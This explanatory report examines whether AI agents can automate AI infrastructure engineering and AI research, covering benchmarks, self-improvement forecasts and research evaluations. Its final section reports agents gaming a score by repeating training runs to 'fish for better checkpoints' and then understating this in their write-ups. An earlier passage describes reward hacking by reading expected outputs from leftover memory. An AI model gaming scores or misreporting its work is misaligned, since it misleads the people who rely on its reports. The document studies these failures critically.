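# Can AI models automate AI infrastructure engineering? The tests, and what they imply for the automation of AI research

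## What AI infrastructure engineers do and how a model can be tested on it

AI infrastructure is the software that trains AI models and runs them for users. It ranges from code for single chips to systems that coordinate thousands of chips. Engineers at AI developers, at chip makers such as NVIDIA and in open-source projects write this software, make it faster and fix it when it breaks. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include chip design, data supply and electricity as well.

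Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks that test whether language models can do AI infrastructure engineering. Forecasters care about the results because a model that improved the software to make training cheaper or faster would let its developer do more with the same chips. If the next model improved the software again, each model could speed up the development of the one after it, which forecasters call recursive self-improvement.

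AI infrastructure engineers work on the software that runs language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in matrices that are stacked in layers. The model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and running it mostly means multiplying matrices. Most of this work is done on GPUs, chips that are good at doing many multiplications at once.

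### One training step

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the software sends a batch of text through the layers and compares the model's prediction for each next token with the token that followed. The backward pass calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These values are the gradients, and a routine called the optimiser uses them to adjust the weights. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind count two matrix multiplications in the forward pass of a simplified layer and four in the backward pass, in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of their 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

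Researchers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch. A compiler can turn that description into kernels, small programs that each run one computation on a GPU, and engineers write the most important kernels by hand. In a plain translation, each operation gets its own kernel, which reads its inputs from the GPU's memory and writes its outputs back. A "fused" kernel reads the inputs once, does several operations, and then writes the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model whose design would have produced hundreds of small operations, so the engineers wrote fused kernels to replace most of them. They also improved the compiler. The ordinary processor had been spending tens or hundreds of microseconds on checks before each kernel started, which can leave a fast GPU idle. The engineers cut this to less than one microsecond.

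Trips to memory matter because a GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can read data. An H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It therefore has to do about 295 operations for each byte it reads to keep all its arithmetic units busy. Work that does fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic wouldn't help, while work that does more is compute-bound.

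For a language model's matrix multiplications, the ratio turns out to be very simple, as Austin and colleagues show in *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the textbook. Multiplying *B* tokens by a matrix with *D* rows and *F* columns takes about 2*BDF* operations. At two bytes per weight, the chip reads about 2*DF* bytes, since the tokens' own data are small by comparison. The ratio is therefore just *B*, the number of tokens, and a GPU needs roughly 300 tokens at once to keep busy. Training usually clears this bar easily. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any program:

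highest speed = the smaller of (operations per byte × memory bandwidth) and (peak arithmetic speed)

Engineers call this limit the roofline, and software such as OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plots how close a program comes to it. When expressed as throughput (work completed per unit of time), it is called the speed-of-light limit for a given workload.

So far this is one chip, and one chip isn't enough. NVIDIA (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, adds up what training has to keep in memory for Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion weights: the weights, the gradients, the optimiser's records and the intermediate results. The total is about 12.9 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers have several ways to split the load, and large runs combine them:

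- Data parallelism gives every chip a copy of the model and different text, and the chips average their gradients during the backward pass. In the "fully sharded" version each chip permanently holds only a slice of the weights and collects the rest of a layer just before using it.
- Tensor parallelism cuts individual matrices into pieces. The chips have to exchange data inside every layer, and the calculation stops until they have.
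- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. There is little traffic, but chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties.
- Context parallelism divides a long text among chips, which then communicate whenever a token has to draw on a distant part of it.

All of these parallelism methods save memory or computing time by adding communication between chips, but the added communication can outweigh the savings. With data parallelism, the amount of communication stays the same however little text each chip processes. Austin and colleagues calculate that a Google TPU v5p chip using one axis of the network needs at least 2,550 tokens per step to keep communication from becoming the bottleneck. Adding chips without enlarging the batch leaves fewer tokens for each chip, so it eventually stops helping.

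Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This saves much of the arithmetic, but all the experts still need memory, so engineers spread them over many chips (expert parallelism). Each token's data then has to travel to its experts and back, which NVIDIA reports can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation. For DeepSeek-V4, engineers divided the experts into waves so that one wave computes while data for the next is in transit. On general workloads for running a trained model, this was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good versions without the overlap.

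The last layer of the stack is the cluster scheduler, which decides which jobs get which machines in a shared data centre. A training run may occupy its machines for weeks, so engineers also need ways to notice a failed chip, replace it and resume from a saved copy of the model.

### One user request

A serving engine is the software that runs a trained model to answer users' prompts. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a prompt through one of them, the open-source engine vLLM. The engine splits the text into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. A scheduler chooses which requests to run next. The GPU does a forward pass, the engine samples a token from the resulting probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

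The work has two phases with very different demands. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, which is usually compute-bound. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones through an operation called attention. Attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. The engine saves these lists in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

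Decode is limited by memory bandwidth. By a rough calculation, an H100 running a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights once, but only about 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A GPU that serves a single user this way leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

The remedy is batching. If 100 users are waiting, one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. vLLM uses continuous batching, so new requests can join after any step instead of waiting for the current group to finish. The KV cache, which grows with every user and every token, often limits the batch size. vLLM allocates cache memory in small blocks, by default 16 tokens each, and can reuse the blocks when several prompts begin with the same text. A very long prompt can delay everyone else's answers, so the engine may process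 it in chunks.

Quantisation eases the same bottleneck by storing numbers in fewer bits. If each weight takes one byte instead of two and the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the chip reads half as much data for the weights. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that one Google chip then needs to process 120 tokens at a time to stay busy, down from 240. DeepSeek's engineers store most of the KV cache in 8 bits, which nearly halves its size. Quantisation also introduces rounding error, and too much of it makes the model's answers worse.

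Serving speed also affects how quickly models can be trained with reinforcement learning, now a common part of training for models that reason at length. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the software updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely, after which the updated model writes new attempts. Researchers call these attempts rollouts, and the same kind of engine that serves users generates them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the time in a training step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. It also cites other teams' measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. If rollouts take 70% of a step, doubling their speed would shorten the step by 35%.

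A faster serving engine would not necessarily help training, though. When the training software waits for all the attempts to finish, the slowest ones determine how long it waits, so raising the average speed may save little time. The serving engine and the training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, because their kernels round differently. Gholipour and colleagues warn that this silently distorts the update.

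### Building, optimising and maintaining

Infrastructure engineers build new components for this stack, make existing ones faster or cheaper, and keep systems running reliably. *DeepSeek-V4* has examples of each kind of work. The engineers had to build a new KV cache layout, and kernels that could read it, because the model's new form of attention broke assumptions behind the usual way of managing the cache. They also overlapped the experts' communication with their arithmetic, an optimisation that should produce the same output sooner.

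The engineers also had to fix problems during the training run. The model's error sometimes jumped suddenly, and going back to an earlier saved copy helped only temporarily. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and found two remedies, though they say they don't fully understand why these work. One remedy adds about 20% to the running time while it is active, so they wrote a detector that switches it on only when a jump occurs. Their kernels gave bit-for-bit identical results on repeated runs, which made faults much easier to reproduce and find.

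The three kinds of work overlap, since a repair may need a new component and a new component has to be fast. The distinction still matters for testing because each kind needs different evidence.

### What a benchmark task contains

A benchmark turns part of an engineer's work into a task that a computer can score. The system being tested is usually an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can edit files, run code and respond to the results. The program that supplies the tools and manages the model's input is called the harness. Claude Code and Codex are two common harnesses.

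The agent starts from existing code and an objective. In an optimisation task, the code already works and serves as the baseline, and the objective might be to produce more tokens per second on a given set of requests. In a building task, the agent has to supply something the code lacks. The task also fixes the hardware, since a kernel that is fast on one GPU may be slow on another, and sets a budget of hours, tokens or attempts. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026), for instance, provides one NVIDIA H20 GPU per task and allows up to 16 submissions on its larger optimisation tasks. The history of real projects is a convenient source of tasks. Designers take an improvement that human engineers made, restore the earlier code, and keep the human version as the reference solution. They then have to cut off the agent's internet access so that it can't look up the answer.

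Next comes the correctness check. "Correct" takes some defining here, because computer arithmetic rounds, and two perfectly good kernels that add the same numbers in a different order may disagree in the last digits. Xing, Zhai and colleagues, in *FlashInfer-Bench*, compare each number *y* that a kernel produces with the number *r* from a slow, plain version of the same computation, and accept it if

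|*y* − *r*| ≤ *a* + *b*·|*r*|

where *a* and *b* are small tolerances. For kernels with low-precision arithmetic they ask only that a set share of the numbers pass, for example 95%. Kernels that sample tokens give different outputs on each run by design, so for these they run the kernel repeatedly and compare the frequencies with the right probabilities. A task about a whole system needs a broader check, often called a quality gate: a faster serving engine must still give acceptable answers, and faster training code must still train the model in the same way. A submission that fails earns no credit.

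The basic score is the speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by the new one, and some benchmarks compare it with the reference solution or with the speed-of-light limit. To time a kernel properly, Xing and colleagues reserve the GPU so that nothing else runs on it, do some untimed warm-up runs, and average the timed runs that follow. They can also run each submission in a separate process, partly so that it can't find the expected outputs in leftover memory. Using those outputs would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task.

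AI infrastructure engineering is easier to test automatically than most skilled work. Timing new code shows almost immediately whether it is faster, with no need for human judges. In FlashInfer-Bench, a complete check of one kernel on one workload took 1.36 seconds on average, so a single GPU could run more than 2,600 checks in an hour. An agent can therefore try a change, measure the result and try again many times.

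The measurement is still a proxy for what engineers want. Shen and colleagues point out that tests provide evidence only about the cases they cover, and that code which does well on recorded traffic or in a simulator may break requirements or cost more in real use. Timing is also much less useful outside optimisation. For a new component, benchmark designers mostly have to rely on pass-or-fail tests, and to test maintenance they first need a system that has broken in a realistic way.

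## The view that infrastructure skill will speed up AI's own development

Some of the researchers who build infrastructure benchmarks see them as tests of recursive self-improvement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Infra*, describe a model's ability to speed up its own training and serving as a key component of it. The argument has a few steps:

1. AI developers can't get as many chips as they want.
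2. The software on those chips decides how much training and research each chip yields, and current software wastes a lot of their capacity.
3. A computer can check cheaply whether new code is faster, so developers can train models to write faster code.
4. Faster code helps to produce the next model, which can then write faster code still.

There is decent evidence for the claims about scarcity, waste and ease of checking. It is much harder to show how much the development of the next model benefits from faster code, and most of the disagreement is about that.

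Wu and colleagues cite a projection that the world will spend $487 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and they note that chip factories can make only a limited number of GPUs. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to get more out of each one to increase output. There seems to be a lot of room to do so. By the estimate they cite, widely used serving engines reach only about 22–38% of their theoretical maximum throughput, so software that reached the maximum would produce 2.6 to 4.5 times as many tokens on the same chips. That isn't achievable in practice, but closing even part of the gap would add as much capacity as a very large number of extra GPUs.

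Training has similar room for speedups. *InfraRSI* (2026) describes an agent-based system for tuning training software, and justifies the work on the grounds that scaling laws "increasingly bind foundation model progress to the throughput of distributed training infrastructure". Scaling laws describe how a model's performance depends on the amount of computation used to train it. The system tuned four training jobs on 8 or 16 GPUs and made them 1.83 times as fast on average, and 2.75 times as fast in the best case. The share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity that went into useful work rose from 17.4% to 30.0%. But 17.4% is a low starting point, so a leading developer with well-tuned code would probably gain less.

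Fast checking matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. An automatic check can score a kernel in a second or two. *Infrathon* (2026), another benchmark of infrastructure optimisation, lists three projects that have explored training agents on such scores: Kevin, CUDA-L1 and CUDA Agent.

An agent that can easily test changes also doesn't need to predict well which ones will help. InfraRSI compared language models' predictions of which changes would speed up training with the measured results, and found a negative correlation. In one case, a model predicted a 2% gain from compiling the training code, and the real gain was 55%. But testing a change on a whole training job takes far more resources than testing one on a kernel. InfraRSI allows for 10 to 20 trials on a training job, against hundreds or thousands for a kernel. On shared machines, timings can also vary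 by more than 6% between identical runs.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the same reasoning covers AI research in general. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, he argues, but AI developers mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the model smarter. An experiment can answer that without any new theory. Patel writes that in AI research "the equivalent of grinding through random conjectures would be enormously valuable", meaning that persistence and wide knowledge, which current models have, would help a lot. This is plausible for small experiments. But an idea whose benefit shows only in a large training run takes far more compute to test than a kernel does, so the shortage of chips matters again.

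### How a faster system would help to build the next model

Faster code can lead to a better model in several ways. Wu and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, faster rollouts and weight updates "enable more iterations within the same compute budget". Researchers can also run more trial experiments on the same chips, or train a larger model in the same time.

The agents themselves run on serving engines too. If an agent makes the engine twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many agents on the same chips, and some of those can go back to work on the engine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a separate feedback loop from the main one, in which more capable models find better ways to train their successors. In the paper's model, the effects of the two loops add together, so the serving loop could push the whole system into self-sustaining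 acceleration even when the main loop is too weak to do so alone. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the gains run out.

The improvements may run out fairly quickly. The same work discusses an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and returns fell much faster than they do for spending on human labour. Proponents can reply that new improvements keep becoming available because every new chip and model design needs new code, as DeepSeek-V4's did. Still, a developer that recovers the same efficiency on each new model only maintains its pace. To accelerate, it would have to recover that efficiency sooner each time or end up closer to the hardware's limit.

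*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) raises the separate problem that agents now make training and serving more efficient without making the research process that produces those improvements more efficient. An agent that halves the cost of a training run gets better at its own job only if the developer uses the savings to train a better model and that model is also better at infrastructure. Cheaper serving is a partial exception, because it immediately makes the agent's own work cheaper.

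Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of AI at the research organisation Forethought, describes a more general loop that doesn't have to involve infrastructure. More capable models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks how strong each link is when the number of chips stays the same. The link from research work to total effort might be the weak one, since researchers can't test their ideas without chips. Infrastructure engineering is unusual because it strengthens that link directly, by letting researchers run more experiments per chip.

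### Gains already in use

The best-known early example is AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in May 2025. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made one important kernel in Gemini's training about 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. Together, the two figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of the training time. Gemini therefore helped to speed up its own training. A 1% saving is meaningful on such an expensive run, but it is far too small to sustain a loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own development.

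Meta followed with *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes an agent that runs continuously in the company's production infrastructure and writes kernels for several kinds of chip, including Meta's own. Meta reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times. The range must partly reflect how well the older code was optimized, because a kernel already close to its hardware limit could not become 17 times as fast. Much of the work serves advertising and recommendation systems. Faster ad ranking frees some chips, but it does little for the next language model unless Meta reassigns them to developing it.

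Companies that serve other developers' models have built similar agents. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system of agents that writes specialised kernels for serving and tests them rigorously. Together AI, which rents out GPUs and serves open models, launched its Together Compiler on November 4, 2026. Cross (2026) reports in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that the compiler's agents try hundreds of candidate kernels in a single run and do overnight what used to take experts weeks. Together AI's own benchmarks show up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on one AMD chip, the MI355X, but nobody has published an independent check.

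Engineers at Together AI must still approve every change before it reaches users, however well the agents do in testing, because a bug in a kernel can take down the whole service. The agents now do much of the search, but people remain responsible for the result. Human review may not slow the work much at present, since reading one finished kernel takes far less time than trying hundreds. It could become a bottleneck if agents start to rewrite large parts of the system every night.

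The agents seem to need less human expertise than their designers expected. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Ian, 2026), by an engineer at Meta, highlights some failed experiments from Together AI's paper on the compiler. Giving the agents a library of background knowledge made their speedups 25–31% smaller in the same amount of time. Starting them off with strategies written by experts worked less well than simply telling them to make the forward pass as fast as possible. Good measurement did help. Together AI's engineers built a test system that filters out random variation in timing and lets agents swap in new kernels quickly. They also built a cost model that discards unpromising ways of splitting a model across chips before any agent spends time on them.

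Ian also describes agents working on the tools themselves. OpenAI has used its coding agent, Codex, to help remove hidden rules from Triton, a widely used language and compiler for GPU kernels. One rule automatically merged a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds differently from the two done separately. OpenAI removed the rule and wrote the merged operation explicitly into the kernels that relied on it. The compiler is now more predictable, which makes it easier for agents to search for faster code. But OpenAI had fixed only its own kernels, and engineers elsewhere had to search hurriedly through theirs when they heard about the change.

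All this is good evidence that agents can do useful infrastructure work outside benchmarks, but much weaker evidence of how much that work speeds up AI development. The speedups are mostly companies' own figures, several are best cases, and apart from AlphaEvolve's 1%, they don't show how much sooner a new model arrived.

### Forecasts that build on AI speeding up research

In November 2026, two prominent forecasts put full automation of AI research, or even superintelligence, about a year away. Both start from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had roughly doubled in speed, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

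The first comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. This surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

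They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached their dates in several ways:

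| What the forecast extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speedup from each point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
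| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their evidence. Most of it comes from one company, and if METR's estimate is wrong, several of the dates move together. The full model is also sensitive to recent history, and its predicted date moved later when the forecasters added the condition that the speedup had been 1.2-fold in May 2026. They published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

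Other people who take the evidence seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence about automating AI research can't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. Progress in other fields might depend on data that is slow to collect, for example.

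The second forecast is by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

Progress comes partly from using more chips for training and partly from better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up improvement in the algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit each per year. If total progress doubles to four units and chips still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, which means they are improving three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

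Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments is no greater than it would have been anyway, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of two to three times takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore settles on about ten times the labour, as if every researcher at Anthropic got ten days of work done each day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

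This estimate is rough, and Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. But the estimate is broadly in line with earlier work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, estimated that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

The speedup would be most worrying if it compounded. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, imagines a doubling of the pace followed by a fourfold and then an eightfold speedup. In Cotra's words, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That extrapolation holds only if METR's estimate is about right and most of the acceleration comes from AI. Each improvement in the models must also keep adding more research labour than the growing difficulty of research takes away, and a shortage of chips must not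 hold back progress. Davidson thinks the doubling so far rules out the strongest claims that chips are the bottleneck, but that they could still become one a bit later.

### How much of the forecasts depends on infrastructure

Neither forecast depends on infrastructure engineering in particular. Lifland and colleagues extend quantities that describe AI research as a whole, and research taste is nearly the opposite of what a speed benchmark measures, because the benchmark's goal is set in advance. Their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was closer to engineering. They favoured a method that extended the speedup AI gives to software engineers until AI could replace them, but that covers all kinds of software, and infrastructure is only a part of it.

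In Cotra's argument, some of the labour that AI speeds up is infrastructure work, but Cotra gives no separate figure for it. Redwood Research did give a separate figure for research engineering. In April it guessed, with low confidence, that AI sped up Anthropic's labour by a factor of about 1.55 overall and about 1.75 in research engineering.

Infrastructure also affects the other half of Cotra's formula, since better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Doubling the number of experiments, with labour unchanged, would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. That would be a large gain for any AI developer, but it would raise the pace only once, and the hardware limits how many more doublings are possible. If serving engines already reach 22–38% of what is possible, better software has room for one or two doublings. Any further acceleration has to come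 from better research ideas or more chips.

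## The view that engineering is not what limits AI research

Some researchers think AI development is already short of good ideas and chips. They accept that agents can write kernels and tune training code, and many expect agents to do most of that work soon. But a research project also needs a question worth asking, sound judgement about what the results mean, and chips to run the experiments on. If those are what limit research, automating engineering won't speed it up very much.

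Developers may be able to train a model to have better judgement, but a shortage of chips would still slow research, because even a model with excellent judgement has to wait for its experiments to finish.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, talked to eight researchers for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Six stressed the importance of planning and coming up with hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this took little time compared with implementing the ideas. All eight said engineering and debugging were slow, and this remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior.

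Owen showed the eight researchers sample tasks from tests then in development. One task was to replace a model's attention with a "sparse" version, in which each token draws on only some of the others, then retrain the model and measure the result. Another was to fix a timing bug in GPU code. Six of the eight predicted that an AI that could do such tasks on its own would automate a substantial share of researchers' working hours, and one estimated 60% of their own time. Another thought automating the attention task would save only "hours or days in a multi-month project". Two objected that their real work was more open-ended than the tests.

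Six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach this level in the near future, which proved too cautious. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that by May 2026 most of the people he met at leading AI developers wrote code entirely through AI systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the claim, but there is also experimental evidence. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster, which is a small piece of infrastructure work. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speedup over the older model, and it excludes any time Opus 4.6 already saved compared with working unaided.

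So AI can now do most of the engineering. Most of the eight expected this to greatly accelerate research, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled would fit that expectation, if it is right. But the share of working hours that AI takes over limits how much research can speed up. Suppose AI did 60% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 40% took as long as before. The researcher would finish 2.5 times as many projects, and no further improvement in engineering could raise that number. By the same calculation, Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold increase in research labour would require AI to take over about 90% of the hours, which for many researchers would have to include a good part of the planning and judging.

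### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do that part. The team, from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave an agent the central question of a good, still unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

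The method avoids some problems with the alternatives. Benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out any research whose success a program can't measure. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but reviewers are overstretched and their decisions depend partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

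Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the predictions less accurate, but not when the data change without reducing accuracy.

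Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for GPUs, and full access to a Linux machine and the open web. The agents could hand work to sub-agents. One sub-agent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

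The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and typeset their papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical problem people had to solve was a bug in OpenClaw itself. This surprised the team, because nearly all of the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

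The papers were bad, though. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the human authors' own early ideas, and they produced a few minor findings that interested the authors. The trouble began when the first experiments disappointed. Kirgis and colleagues read through the logs and found five recurring failures:

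- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and then presented weak negative results as real findings.
- They didn't solve problems creatively. When a reviewer criticised the design of an experiment, they added caveats or narrowed the claim.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it committed to a paper claiming that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal.
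- They managed time and money badly. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any moment.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

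One of Owen's 2024 interviewees foresaw part of this. The interviewee asked whether, when an agent reports that a new method didn't work, you should conclude that the method is bad or that the agent made a mistake. Users face the same problem with an agent that drops good ideas after weak tests, even when all its code runs.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts criticized, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning, training agents to do research much as they now train them to write kernels. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. AI reviewers may also be unreliable judges of originality.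 Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from October 2026, found that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts.

### How much two papers can show

Two papers show very little about how often agents succeed. Before the runs, the median collaborator gave an agent a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". An agent with that chance would fail on both papers 49% of the time, and even an agent with a 75% chance would fail on both about 6% of the time.

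The evidence about why the agents failed is better. Neither paper came close to succeeding, and the same failures appeared in two earlier pilot runs. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. That agent did better in finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small to settle anything, and it contributed nothing new. It also spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) found similar impatience and poor use of resources in older models such as GPT-5.

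The graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team are also known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, which they disclose. Bias is unlikely to explain the scores of 1 and 2, since the agents' own AI reviewer also recommended rejecting the papers, though less firmly. But the standard was high. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, and the agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing worth reporting.

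A more serious limit is that the models tested are already old. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI research, though they hope to get access. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 mostly made shallow changes such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. But newer models still fall short on some real research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

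It is also unclear how much AI development depends on this kind of research, as Kirgis and colleagues admit. A company that wants a better model needs a training method that raises the model's scores, which a program can measure, rather than a paper that would impress a referee.

### InnovationEval: rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI has tested agents on that narrower goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The agent has to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again.

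The published method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It is used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut off their internet access and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

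On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from changes outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye counted only the permitted part and compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although Anthropic's limits on the model may have contributed to that result.

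Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The agents in the shadow evaluations had been much more honest, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may have been that InnovationEval gave the agents a score to raise. A person therefore has to check all of the work, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

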